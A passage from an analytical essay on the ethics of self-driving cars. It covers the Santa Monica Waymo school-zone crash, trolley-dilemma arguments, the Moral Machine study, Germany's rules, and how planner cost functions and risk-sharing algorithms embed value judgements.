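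It is also unclear whether the car had been speeding. It hit the girl about 40 feet (12.2 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone. Newton infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that it was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it, though the car's log would settle the question. If the car reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s², it used about 5.9 metres of that distance, leaving 6.3 metres in which to speed up from 15 to 17 mph. This takes an acceleration of only 1 m/s², which is gentle for a car that has just turned out of a junction.

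Newton also writes that the NTSB concluded the Waymo did not behave recklessly. In its preliminary report, the board draws no such conclusion and says it is still investigating every aspect of the crash. NHTSA is examining how the system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, including whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Neither agency has published final findings. On November 9, NHTSA opened a separate query about Waymo and school buses, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) still mentioned the Santa Monica investigation without reporting an outcome.

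### Quick braking and earlier caution

By the earlier calculation, this car could have stopped in time from any speed up to 15.9 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²), so slowing by little more than 1 mph would have been enough. Waymo's speeds of 17 and 6 mph are approximate, but if each is off by half a mile an hour in the less favourable direction, the limit is still 15.2 mph (the square root of 16.5² − 6.5²), and a car at 15 mph would have stopped.

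The calculation assumes that the car would have braked just as hard and that the girl would have appeared at the same distance. The second assumption can't be exactly right. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 for the previous five seconds, it would have been 4.5 metres further back when she stepped out and would probably have had more room to brake.

The same physics allows a comparison between drivers at different speeds. Suppose everyone brakes at 7 m/s² and the Waymo took 0.3 seconds to react. The girl must then have been 5.9 metres away when she came into view, and Waymo's attentive human, who hits her at 14 mph, must take 0.6 seconds to react. The table adds a driver who takes 1.5 seconds, Green's figure for reacting to a surprise.

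| Speed when she appears | ADS (0.3 s) hits at | Attentive model (0.6 s) hits at | Surprised driver (1.5 s) hits at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | 10 mph | 15 mph |
| 12 mph | stops | stops | 12 mph |

At any given speed, the ADS does at least as well as either human driver, and at 17 mph it does much better. Waymo's model overstates how well people do, because an ordinary surprised driver at that speed would not have braked before the impact. But the attentive human avoids the girl at 12 mph, while the ADS still hits her at 17 mph despite reacting faster.

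Caution also shortens a person's reaction time. A driver who slows down because a child might run out is already expecting it, so Green's 0.7 seconds is a better estimate than his 1.5 seconds. With that reaction time, the driver would stop just in time from 12 mph.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on automated driving for decades, bases his criticism of Waymo on this kind of driver. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026), he argues that NIEON starts too late, because it measures the response to a visible child and ignores whether the car should already have slowed down. He writes that a child appearing between cars outside a school was an ordinary event for a Friday dropoff. He also told Axios that young drivers react faster than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records.

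Koopman's objection applies beyond schools. Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door that a driver had just opened, and the company said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman replies that a careful driver who saw someone finish parking on a busy street might have slowed or moved left before the door opened. He grants that without video, nobody outside Zoox can tell whether there was any visible warning.

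Waymo deserves some credit for caution too, since its car was travelling 8 mph below the 25 mph limit at the crash site. The table suggests that at 25 mph it would have hit the girl at about 21 mph, with the same quick reaction. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. But a driver doing 12 mph would have been more cautious than the Waymo, whose only advantage would then have been its quicker reaction.

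Koopman also suggested to Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route. That would have been difficult, because the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and had to leave. Driving past the queue at 12 mph instead of 17 would have been easier and added about five seconds per 100 metres.

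## What can constructed crash dilemmas show about a car that drives itself?

Koopman and Waymo could argue about the right speed past a school because a real crash had raised the question. Many rules in driving software are never tested by a real crash. Lin gives two reasons for testing them on invented ones: an invented case works like a laboratory experiment, and a programmed swerve, unlike a reflex, needs a justification. The two reasons are independent, so an objection to one may not affect the other.

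### The invented case as an experiment

Lin compares dilemmas to sending spiders into orbit to see how near-weightlessness affects their webs. It would be silly to object that spiders don't live in space. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. To find out whether a feature of a situation matters morally, one has to change that feature and keep everything else the same.
2. Real crashes differ from one another in many ways at once, but two invented cases can differ in only one.
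3. A feature that matters in an invented case also matters in real crashes.
4. So invented cases can show what a car's rules ought to take into account, even if the cases never happen.

Lin leaves the third premise unstated, and most critics attack it.

The argument works best when a case serves as a counterexample to a rule, such as "if a crash is unavoidable, do the least harm". In one of Lin's cases, the car must swerve into one of two motorcyclists, who are alike except that one wears a helmet. Under the rule, the car hits the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. This penalises him for taking a precaution, and riders who learn of the rule may stop wearing helmets. Anyone who proposed the rule now has to defend a consequence they had probably not thought of, though the case doesn't prove that the car should hit the other rider.

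Another case works more like a software test. An automated car waits at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The car is programmed to avoid a rear-end crash if it can do so safely, so it turns right. The truck carries on through the junction and kills some of the children. If the car had stayed put, its passenger might have had whiplash.

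The rule's fault is that "safely" covers only the people the car itself might hit and leaves out the people it is shielding. The rule sounds harmless, and the earlier examples of stopped cars hit from behind make it look attractive. An invented case is enough to show a programmer the fault, regardless of how often trucks approach junctions in this way.

The comparison with spiders is imperfect because a biologist can look at the web, whereas the result of a dilemma is somebody's judgement, and judgements differ. Lin gives reasons for sparing the eight-year-old girl over the grandmother, such as the years the girl has ahead of her, but he also points out that the engineers' association IEEE commits its more than 430,000 members not to discriminate by age. The case shows that a programmer can't work out from physics which of them the car should hit, though it doesn't settle the choice either.

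### A reflex and a plan

The second argument is about who made the decision and when:

1. A startled driver has no time to think, so a bad swerve is a reflex, which other people generally excuse.
2. A car's swerve follows from choices that its developers made months or years earlier, without time pressure.
3. People who harm others through a choice they had time to consider owe a justification, and cannot plead surprise.
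4. So developers owe a justification for how their cars crash, even when a human driver would have done the same thing.

The law broadly supports the first premise. Lin notes that a driver who is startled by a small animal, veers into oncoming traffic and kills a family is unlikely to face criminal charges for that alone. In civil cases, many American states recognise some form of the sudden emergency doctrine, under which a jury compares the driver with a reasonable person who faces the same emergency and also has no time to think. Drivers normally lose this protection if they created the emergency through their own carelessness, for example by speeding past a school.

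The reason for the allowance doesn't apply to a developer, who was never surprised. The exception also matters because it directs attention to the seconds before the emergency, where Koopman looked for fault in the Santa Monica case.

Lin goes further. If the programmer of the car at the junction knew that the children might die, he writes, one could construe the result as premeditated homicide, and if she didn't know, as gross negligence. Both charges are too strong. Any braking policy will foreseeably lead to some deaths across a large fleet, as will any speed limit, but choosing such a policy is different from intending to kill someone. Overlooking a possibility is negligent only if reasonable care would have revealed it. The developer still owes a justification, and in many cases there will be a good one.

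Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, has compared the trolley problem with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end crash. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned in a Pinto. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award, citing evidence that Ford had known of the danger and put off inexpensive fixes to save money. Ford had made the decision calmly rather than in a panic, and this counted against the company, as Lin's argument would predict.

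But Ford had weighed safety against money rather than choosing between victims. If planning a car's behavior in advance creates a duty to justify it, that duty covers the car's following distance and its speed outside a school as much as its last-second swerve. Lin's second argument is therefore sound, but it gives no reason to treat dilemmas as especially important. The Robohub article makes a related complaint that the reality of automated cars sometimes killing people has turned into an "illusion" that choosing whom to kill is a paramount challenge. Its author belonged to an influential working group that briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation.

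Lin wants companies to explain in advance how their cars will treat people in a crash. But the Pinto case also gives them a reason to avoid the question, because a plaintiff's lawyer can read a written answer to a jury.

### Certain outcomes and uncertain ones

In 2016 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued against drawing conclusions about real cases from invented ones, because a car has to reason about risks, which is "categorically different" from reasoning about the known outcomes of a trolley case. Goodall published a similar criticism in 2016, according to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023).

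Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. It gives each world *w* a probability, *p*(*w*), and gives each outcome a value, *u*. It then chooses the action with the highest total of

*p*(*w*) × *u*(outcome of the action in *w*)

added up over all the worlds.

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 10% chance of stepping out. If she does and the car keeps going, she dies, which counts as −1,000. If the car brakes hard, the driver behind will certainly bump it and give someone a sore neck, which counts as −5. Continuing scores 0.1 × −1,000 = −100 and braking scores −5, so the car brakes. The 10% comes from the prediction software. The −1,000 and the −5 are moral judgements that someone has to make before the car can maximise expected value, and Keeling claims only that trolley cases help with these judgements.

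Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, objects that this misses the point. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing people to risk needs its own moral assessment. For Hansson, people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. One manoeuvre might put a 1% risk of death on a single cyclist, and another a 0.1% risk on each of ten pedestrians. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 either way, so a formula that counts only deaths rates the two equally. Many people would think one manoeuvre worse, though they might disagree about which.

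Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to distinguish killing from letting die, so he could also include exposure to risk among them. But a case in which everyone's fate is certain can't show how much weight that exposure should get. Keeling is right that certainty doesn't make trolley cases irrelevant, but they do leave out something a car needs, as Lundgren argues.

The obvious remedy is to include probabilities in the case. Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that an author can stipulate that a switch has an 80% chance of diverting the trolley. Lin had already done something similar. In his example, you are riding in an automated car on a cliff road when a school bus carrying 28 children comes round the bend, partly in your lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, which endangers 30 people including you and the bus driver,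 or drive off the cliff, which is certain to kill you. He compares this with hitting a car carrying five people, which endangers six.

| Average chance of death in the collision | Expected deaths, bus | Expected deaths, car |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 33% | 10 | 2 |

Driving off the cliff causes exactly one death, so a car that minimises expected deaths will do it whenever the figure in the table is above one. For the bus, the tipping point is a one-in-30 chance of death (about 3.3%). If the software estimates 5% when the truth is 2%, the car kills its passenger by mistake. Nobody can predict the death rate in a particular collision that precisely. This problem would not show up in a version of the dilemma with certain outcomes, and it is a reason not to let a car choose a certain death based on an estimate this close to the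 tipping point.

### Who caused the danger

Nyholm and Smids found another difference, which concerns responsibility. Nyholm writes that when philosophy teachers present the trolley problem, a student often asks whether someone would go to jail for pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The teacher usually says to set that question aside, but nobody can do that after a real crash. The philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm add that the people in standard trolley cases are all equally innocent, whereas in traffic someone may have caused the danger by driving recklessly. It may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

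Keeling replies that leaving out one morally relevant feature doesn't make the others irrelevant. This is correct, and an author who wants to study fault can write a case in which one of the two people ran a red light. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White draw on the first papers on the trolley problem to distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from uninvolved bystanders.

Some critics reject the exercise. When the novelist Dorothy Allison was asked whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one, she declined to choose and asked why there weren't more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks this is the right response to most trolley cases. The equivalent for cars is Koopman's question about why the car was going so fast, which is a good question for whoever designs the next version. But a car that is already too close to stop will still do something, and Allison's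 answer doesn't help decide what it should do.

Nyholm concludes that the comparison with trolley cases is almost certain to be useful, because even the differences clarify what matters about real crashes. By that standard, almost any comparison would be useful. A more practical worry is that dilemmas may take too much attention from other issues.

### One crash or every crash

Himmelreich also raises that worry and would rather study ordinary situations, such as how hard to brake on the way to a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out. Small shifts of risk add up in such situations, as they do with a car's position in its lane. He also thinks that an individual answers a trolley case with a moral verdict, while a society that disagrees about morality needs a political compromise.

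Keeling accepts that the public must be able to live with the rules, but denies that public acceptance is enough. Most people accept laws against theft, which rest partly on moral argument, and a rule could be popular and still be wrong. He says less against the first point, and he doesn't need to say more, because researchers can study both crossings and dilemmas.

Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's algorithm compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that is best for the person with the worst chance. If swerving would leave one person a 20% chance and going straight would leave each of five people a 30% chance, the car goes straight, although 3.5 of the five would die on average. Keeling concedes that real cars can't follow such algorithms, because they don't know these chances and because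 much of their software learns from examples instead of applying written rules. He wants to use dilemmas earlier, when engineers, philosophers and others are working out what the design should respect. Lundgren objects that this leaves out the hard part, which is turning the results into something a company can program.

Basl and Behrends explain why that step is hard. They imagine two programmers arguing about how to train a car. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes in the training data so that the car does the right thing in them. The other wants to leave them out because they are rare and training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into more crashes. If both want to save as many lives as possible, and the second programmer is right about the training, they should leave these crashes out and accept that their car may one day drive into five people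 when it could have hit one.

Even a small decline in the safety of ordinary driving could outweigh the benefit of training a car for dilemmas. The earlier illustrative estimate was one choice between victims every 9.7 billion miles. At the 2024 US rate, about 115 people die on the road over that distance. If the training saved four lives each time such a choice arose but made ordinary driving 4% more deadly, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

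The argument depends on whether such a trade-off exists, which is a question for engineers. A developer might be able to add a separate emergency program that doesn't affect normal driving. Trolley cases could still be useful on Basl and Behrends's view, since their two programmers could have reached the principle of saving the most lives by thinking about one. They think the mistake is to copy the verdict on the trolley case into a car that faces a similar-looking crash.

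Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that one should divert the trolley from five people to one. He still concludes that an automated car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Agreeing about the trolley evidently does not settle what the car should do. Lawlor's conclusion is close to Chatham's advice to brake hard, though he reaches it by a different argument.

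### What the Moral Machine measured

Other researchers asked the public through a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors an automated car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and they clicked on the one they preferred. Each session had 13 crashes. In one example, the car can go straight and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The site varied nine things, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

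*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. According to the accepted manuscript, more than 2.3 million people took part. The researchers calculated how much each feature changed the probability that people would spare a character, averaged over the scene's other features. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

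The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, which corresponds to sparing the young roughly three times in four when choosing between the two. People also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Their preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak.

About 490,000 participants completed a survey on their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed any of the preferences. Preferences differed more between countries, and the 130 countries with at least 100 participants formed three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.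 People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

### Why the preferences don't make a driving rule

Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers should at least know what the public thinks, because people won't buy or tolerate automated cars whose rules they find repugnant. They don't say that cars should follow these results. They predict a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. The experiment may well be useful for forecasting public anger, although its participants chose to take part and aren't a representative sample of their countries.

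Some researchers have proposed combining such votes into instructions for cars. One problem is that a common preference can still be a bad reason. Lundgren writes that a majority preference for a racist policy would give no guidance about what to do. The Moral Machine provides a milder example, since few people would want a car that gives priority to saving executives. The website also made visitors pick one outcome, with no way to say that a car should ignore status or age.

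The experiment also didn't measure preferences about risks, and these can't be reliably inferred from preferences about deaths that are certain to occur. Psychologists have known for decades that people depart from the expected-value formula when outcomes are uncertain, so a person who would spare one child over one adult may not accept a 2% risk to an adult in place of a 1% risk to a child.

Knowing the average effects of age and of crossing illegally is also not enough to decide what a car should do when it must choose between two pensioners crossing on a green signal and a teenager crossing on a red one. The experiment drew on some 26 million possible scenes. Lundgren considers this far too few to cover real traffic, because every scene had two options and no uncertainty.

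People don't want the same rule for every car. In earlier work by the same team, which Nyholm describes, they wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own to protect whoever was inside. Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, said at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's automated cars would put their occupants first. After headlines that Mercedes would let its cars kill pedestrians, the company distanced itself from the remark. A survey only about other people's cars would have misled Mercedes about its customers, while one only about respondents' own cars would have ignored everybody else on the road.

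### Judgements about ordinary traffic

In 2023, Dario Cecchini and colleagues at North Carolina State University proposed asking people about driving situations they might recognise instead. In one scenario, a parent taking a child to school has to decide whether to stop at a traffic light. The researchers vary whether the parent is caring, whether he obeys the signal and whether the trip ends in an accident, which makes eight versions. Comparing people's ratings of the versions shows how much each element affects their judgement. The method keeps the experimental control that Lin wanted but applies it to an everyday choice.

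The 2025 study of philosophers tested this approach on 274 people with advanced training in philosophy. According to the university, utilitarians, who judge actions by their results, reached the same conclusions about the drivers as philosophers who put duties or character first, though the two groups might have been expected to disagree.

This agreement is encouraging, since disagreement between moral theories is one reason to doubt that anyone can program ethics into a car. But agreement may be easier to reach when little is at stake, and these judgments are about people. An automated car has no character, caring or abusive, so one of the three elements has no obvious counterpart in software. These studies also share a weakness with the Moral Machine, because they record what people think of a driver's action but don't show how a planner should weigh a late arrival against a slightly higher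 risk.

### The German rules

Germany has gone furthest in turning the debate into law. In 2017 a government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving, which Awad and colleagues described the next year as the only official guidance of its kind so far. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property when harm is unavoidable. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution. Under the same rule, programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

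The rule contradicts most Moral Machine participants' preference on age. Awad and colleagues concluded that a government with such a rule would have to explain to the public why children get no special status.

The commission's rules were only advice. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, and section 1e of the act now sets requirements for their accident-avoidance systems. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must consider the importance of the interests at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger a human life, it may not weigh the lives further by personal characteristics.

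The last requirement partly answers Lin's opening question, because a car in Germany may not choose between the girl and the grandmother by age. It doesn't clearly answer the trolley question, since the number of people on each side is not a personal characteristic. Other cases are harder to classify. An older person is more likely to die in the same impact, so software that estimates injuries accurately could treat people differently by age even if no programmer intended it. It is also debatable whether a motorcyclist's helmet counts as a personal characteristic.

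The ban applies only when danger to one life or another is unavoidable. The software may still classify a small figure between parked cars as probably a child, predict that the child will run, and slow the car. Using the same classification to choose one victim over another is unlawful. An inspector checking compliance therefore has to find out how the software uses the distinction between children and adults, not just whether it makes one.

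## Where does driving software contain value judgements?

An inspector checking a car against the German ban on weighing lives by age would probably start with the planner's cost function. In a simple version, the planner multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity, adds up the results, and then adds something for lost time and an uncomfortable ride:

*cost* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *a* × delay + *b* × discomfort

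Better data can improve the estimates of the probabilities (*p*), but crash data alone can't supply the weights *a* and *b*, because these set how much danger is acceptable for a quicker or smoother trip. The severities (*s*) mix fact and judgement. Crash records can show how often a 20-mph impact breaks a cyclist's leg, but not how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

### The price of a needless stop

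Take the earlier choice between braking hard and driving on past a pedestrian who may step off the kerb, with letters in place of the numbers. Hitting her costs *H*. A hard stop costs *B*, for the jolt, the delay and the chance that the driver behind runs into the car. If the software puts the chance that she steps out at *p*, carrying on has an expected cost of *pH*, so the car brakes when

*p* > *B*/*H*

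This counts *B* for every hard stop. If *B* is counted only for needless stops, the threshold is *B*/(*H* + *B*), which is almost the same when *H* is much larger than *B*.

If two programs both set *H* at 1,000, the one that sets *B* at 10 brakes above 1%, and the one that sets *B* at 50 brakes above 5%.

| Estimated chance of a pedestrian | Expected cost of carrying on | Program with *B* = 10 | Program with *B* = 50 |
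|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | carries on | carries on |
| 3% | 30 | brakes | carries on |
| 10% | 100 | brakes | brakes |

The programs behave identically unless the estimate falls between 1% and 5%. If the estimate is 3% and accurate, a pedestrian steps out in about three of every 100 scenes. The first program stops in all 100, about 97 times needlessly. The second never stops and hits about three people. Engineers can estimate how many of the needless stops would injure somebody in the car behind and include that in *B*. They still have to decide how many jolts and delays are worth preventing one collision. Real developers face this choice too, as Uber's rules on hard braking showed after the crash in Tempe.

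A test drive could easily fail to reveal the difference. If such scenes occurred once every 10,000 miles on average, a 1,000-mile test would have about a 90% chance of including none. Published benchmarks can fail to reveal it too. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that scores manoeuvres for collisions, distance to other vehicles, progress and comfort. Its developers found that changing the weights had only a minor effect on performance in a benchmark of difficult scenes. They took this as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable for an average score, but two sets of weights can produce the same average and still lead to different manoeuvres in the few scenes where safety and progress conflict.

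The braking example therefore supports the limited claim that a program can contain a value judgement that only certain scenes reveal. Those scenes needn't involve an unavoidable crash or a choice of whom to hit. They needn't even be rare, since a car's software might make a 3% estimate several times a day in a busy shopping street.

### When the estimate is wrong

Odd behaviour in such a scene may come from poor prediction rather than from values. Suppose the program with *B* = 10 underestimates the chance of a pedestrian fivefold. When the true chance is 3%, it estimates 0.6% and doesn't brake. It starts braking only when the true chance passes 5%, as an accurate program with *B* = 50 would. Somebody watching the car therefore can't tell whether it undervalues pedestrians or predicts them badly.

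An engineer can tell the two explanations apart if the car's log records the estimate. The engineer could collect all the scenes in which the software estimated about a 3% chance that a pedestrian would step out, and count how often one did. If it happened 3% of the time, the estimates are sound and the failure to brake comes from the weight the software gives to a collision relative to braking. If it happened 15% of the time, the prediction software needs fixing.

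Even with accurate estimates and a full record of braking, an observer can work out only the ratio of *B* to *H*. A program that sets *B* to 10 and *H* to 1,000 drives exactly like one that sets them to 1,000 and 100,000, provided the second program's other weights are also 100 times larger. An observer can therefore infer from a car's driving how its software trades one harm or inconvenience against another, but not the absolute value it assigns to a life.

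### Google's table of harms

A Google patent gives an unusually explicit example of a value judgement. It covers active sensing, which means moving a car or its sensors to get a better view. An automated car has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from there, and a 90% chance if it moves into the left-hand lane. Full knowledge of the light is worth 100 points, so the move gains 30 points. The software weighs this gain against the following risks.

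| Bad event | Risk magnitude | Probability | Risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Getting hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Getting hit from behind by a vehicle approaching in the left-hand lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the middle of the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Losing information from the camera in its current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
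| Losing information from another sensor in its current position | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Interference with a planned right turn at the light | 50 | 100% if a turn is planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

If no turn is planned, the penalties total 8 and the move scores 30 − 8 = 22. This is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If a right turn is planned, the penalties total 58 and the car stays in its lane.

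The patent's figures make hitting a pedestrian as bad as five collisions with oncoming vehicles, or 2,000 missed turns. Under its other figures, the car could change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian stayed below 0.013%, or about one in 7,700, which is a large risk for that benefit. The patent also counts annoyed passengers as a bad event, and suggests that hitting a police car or ambulance may have a higher magnitude than hitting another vehicle.

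The patent describes these numbers as illustrative. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later received a patent with the same title, Teller and Lombrozo's *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (2022). That shows continued interest in the method, but neither patent establishes that any car uses a table like this one.

Researchers also publish such weights for experiments. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a simulator study of how software can learn a person's preferences, the target behaviour in one scenario gives traffic cones a weight of 40 and speed a weight of 5. In another scenario, with a puddle, the weight for cones is 20 and the weight for speed is still 5, so a cone counts half as much relative to speed. This is harmless in a simulator, but it would matter if the obstacle were a person.

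Value judgements can also enter through active sensing, before the planner compares any manoeuvres. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues propose varying a lidar's range by direction according to the risk of missing something there. They would prioritise crosswalks because missing a pedestrian has far greater financial consequences than missing a distant vehicle. That is sensible, but a lidar with limited power may then take longer to detect someone who crosses elsewhere. An engineer investigating a late detection might find that the sensor had worked as designed and that the delay came from a judgement about where to look.

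### A planner designed to share risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) set out to make value judgements explicit. At each step, their planner generates many trajectories (paths with speeds attached). It then estimates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do.

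The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, with masses *m* and speeds *v* and an angle *α* between their directions of travel, the change is

Δ*v* = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

If a 1,500-kg car travelling at 30 mph hits a 75-kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 mph and the car's by only 1.4 mph. The planner converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

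*H* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash data, with *c*₂ depending on where the impact falls, so that *H* corresponds to the probability of at least a serious injury. The model uses separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. It excludes age and sex, as the German rules require of a car choosing between lives. The researchers also deliberately avoided ranking death against lifelong disability, so two collisions with the same chance of at least a serious injury get the same score even if one is much more likely to kill.

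The planner rejects any trajectory that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* if a safer one is available. In the paper's example, the car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would be too risky. If no acceptable trajectory is left, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

Among acceptable trajectories, the risk part of the cost combines four more principles:

- The *Bayes* term is the average risk of everyone detected, so it favours the lowest total risk.
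- The *equality* term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The *maximin* term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence.
- The *responsibility* term subtracts part of the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

These principles can disagree. The following figures are invented, for a car and a cyclist on a narrow road.

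| Manoeuvre | Car's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.001 | 0.009 | **0.005** | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Pass wide, near oncoming traffic | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | **0** | 0.6 |
| Follow the cyclist | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 0.003 | **0.3** |

The Bayes principle favours passing close, equality favours passing wide, and maximin favours following the cyclist. If all three have equal weight, the result depends on the exponent in the maximin term. With an exponent of 5, the car follows the cyclist. With an exponent of 15, the worst-case harm hardly counts and the car passes wide. A programmer could easily mistake the choice of exponent for a technical detail.

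The responsibility term has a similar problem. In the 2022 version, the Bayes term divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but the responsibility term doesn't. With four road users, a person's risk *R* adds *R*/4 to the cost, but if that person is 50% responsible, the deduction is *R*/2. On these two terms alone, putting the person at greater risk lowers the cost, so the planner would favour it. Geisslinger and colleagues say they wanted to rule this out. Dividing the deduction by four as well would solve the problem, and the code may do so. Their tests don't show whether it does, because they didn't include the responsibility term.

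Responsibility is also hard to judge from a car. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who has run into the road to escape an attacker.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They gave its ethical principles equal weights and compared it with a "selfish" planner, which considered only the automated car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar.

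But these are the planner's own risk estimates. In the crashes that occurred in the simulations, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. Both are plausible, but the experiment then gives clearer evidence of a fairer distribution of estimated risk than of greater safety for pedestrians.

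The team published the planner's code, so anyone can examine it. TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* lets a user choose "ethical", "ego" or "standard" weights with a single option. Running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on suitable hardware. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of final weights to future research and public agreement.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this planner still considers risk only from the automated car's point of view. The car may have information showing that it is safe to overtake through another driver's blind spot, while that driver has no idea where the car will go next. They also report that Kirchmair and Paulo, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), object that Geisslinger's team took some principles out of context and that these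 principles may conflict.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can be set to minimise the car's own risk, other road users' risk as the car estimates it from their perspective, or the average of the two. At a simulated T-junction, the car turned left before another vehicle arrived when it minimised only its own risk, but stopped and waited on the other two settings. Across 683 scenarios, minimising the average rather than only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered other road users' risk by 8.4–22.3%. Minimising only other road users' risk gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the automated car.

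The average setting was bound to do well on total risk, since that is close to what it minimises. The size of the trade-off is more informative, although the other vehicles didn't react to the automated car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reports an even better result for a learned planner on 75 scenarios from Waymo's data. Its ethical mode gave other people the lowest risk and kept the car's own risk similar to that of the selfish mode, or even lower. But no mode could have a lower own risk than one that truly minimised it, so the selfish mode had probably not learned its task fully. It is too early to conclude that a car can consider others without adding risk for its passengers.

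A fleet's total crash count wouldn't show which of these settings it used. Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico* that a system could reduce crashes overall while shifting danger from its passengers to pedestrians and cyclists.

### How people would divide the risk

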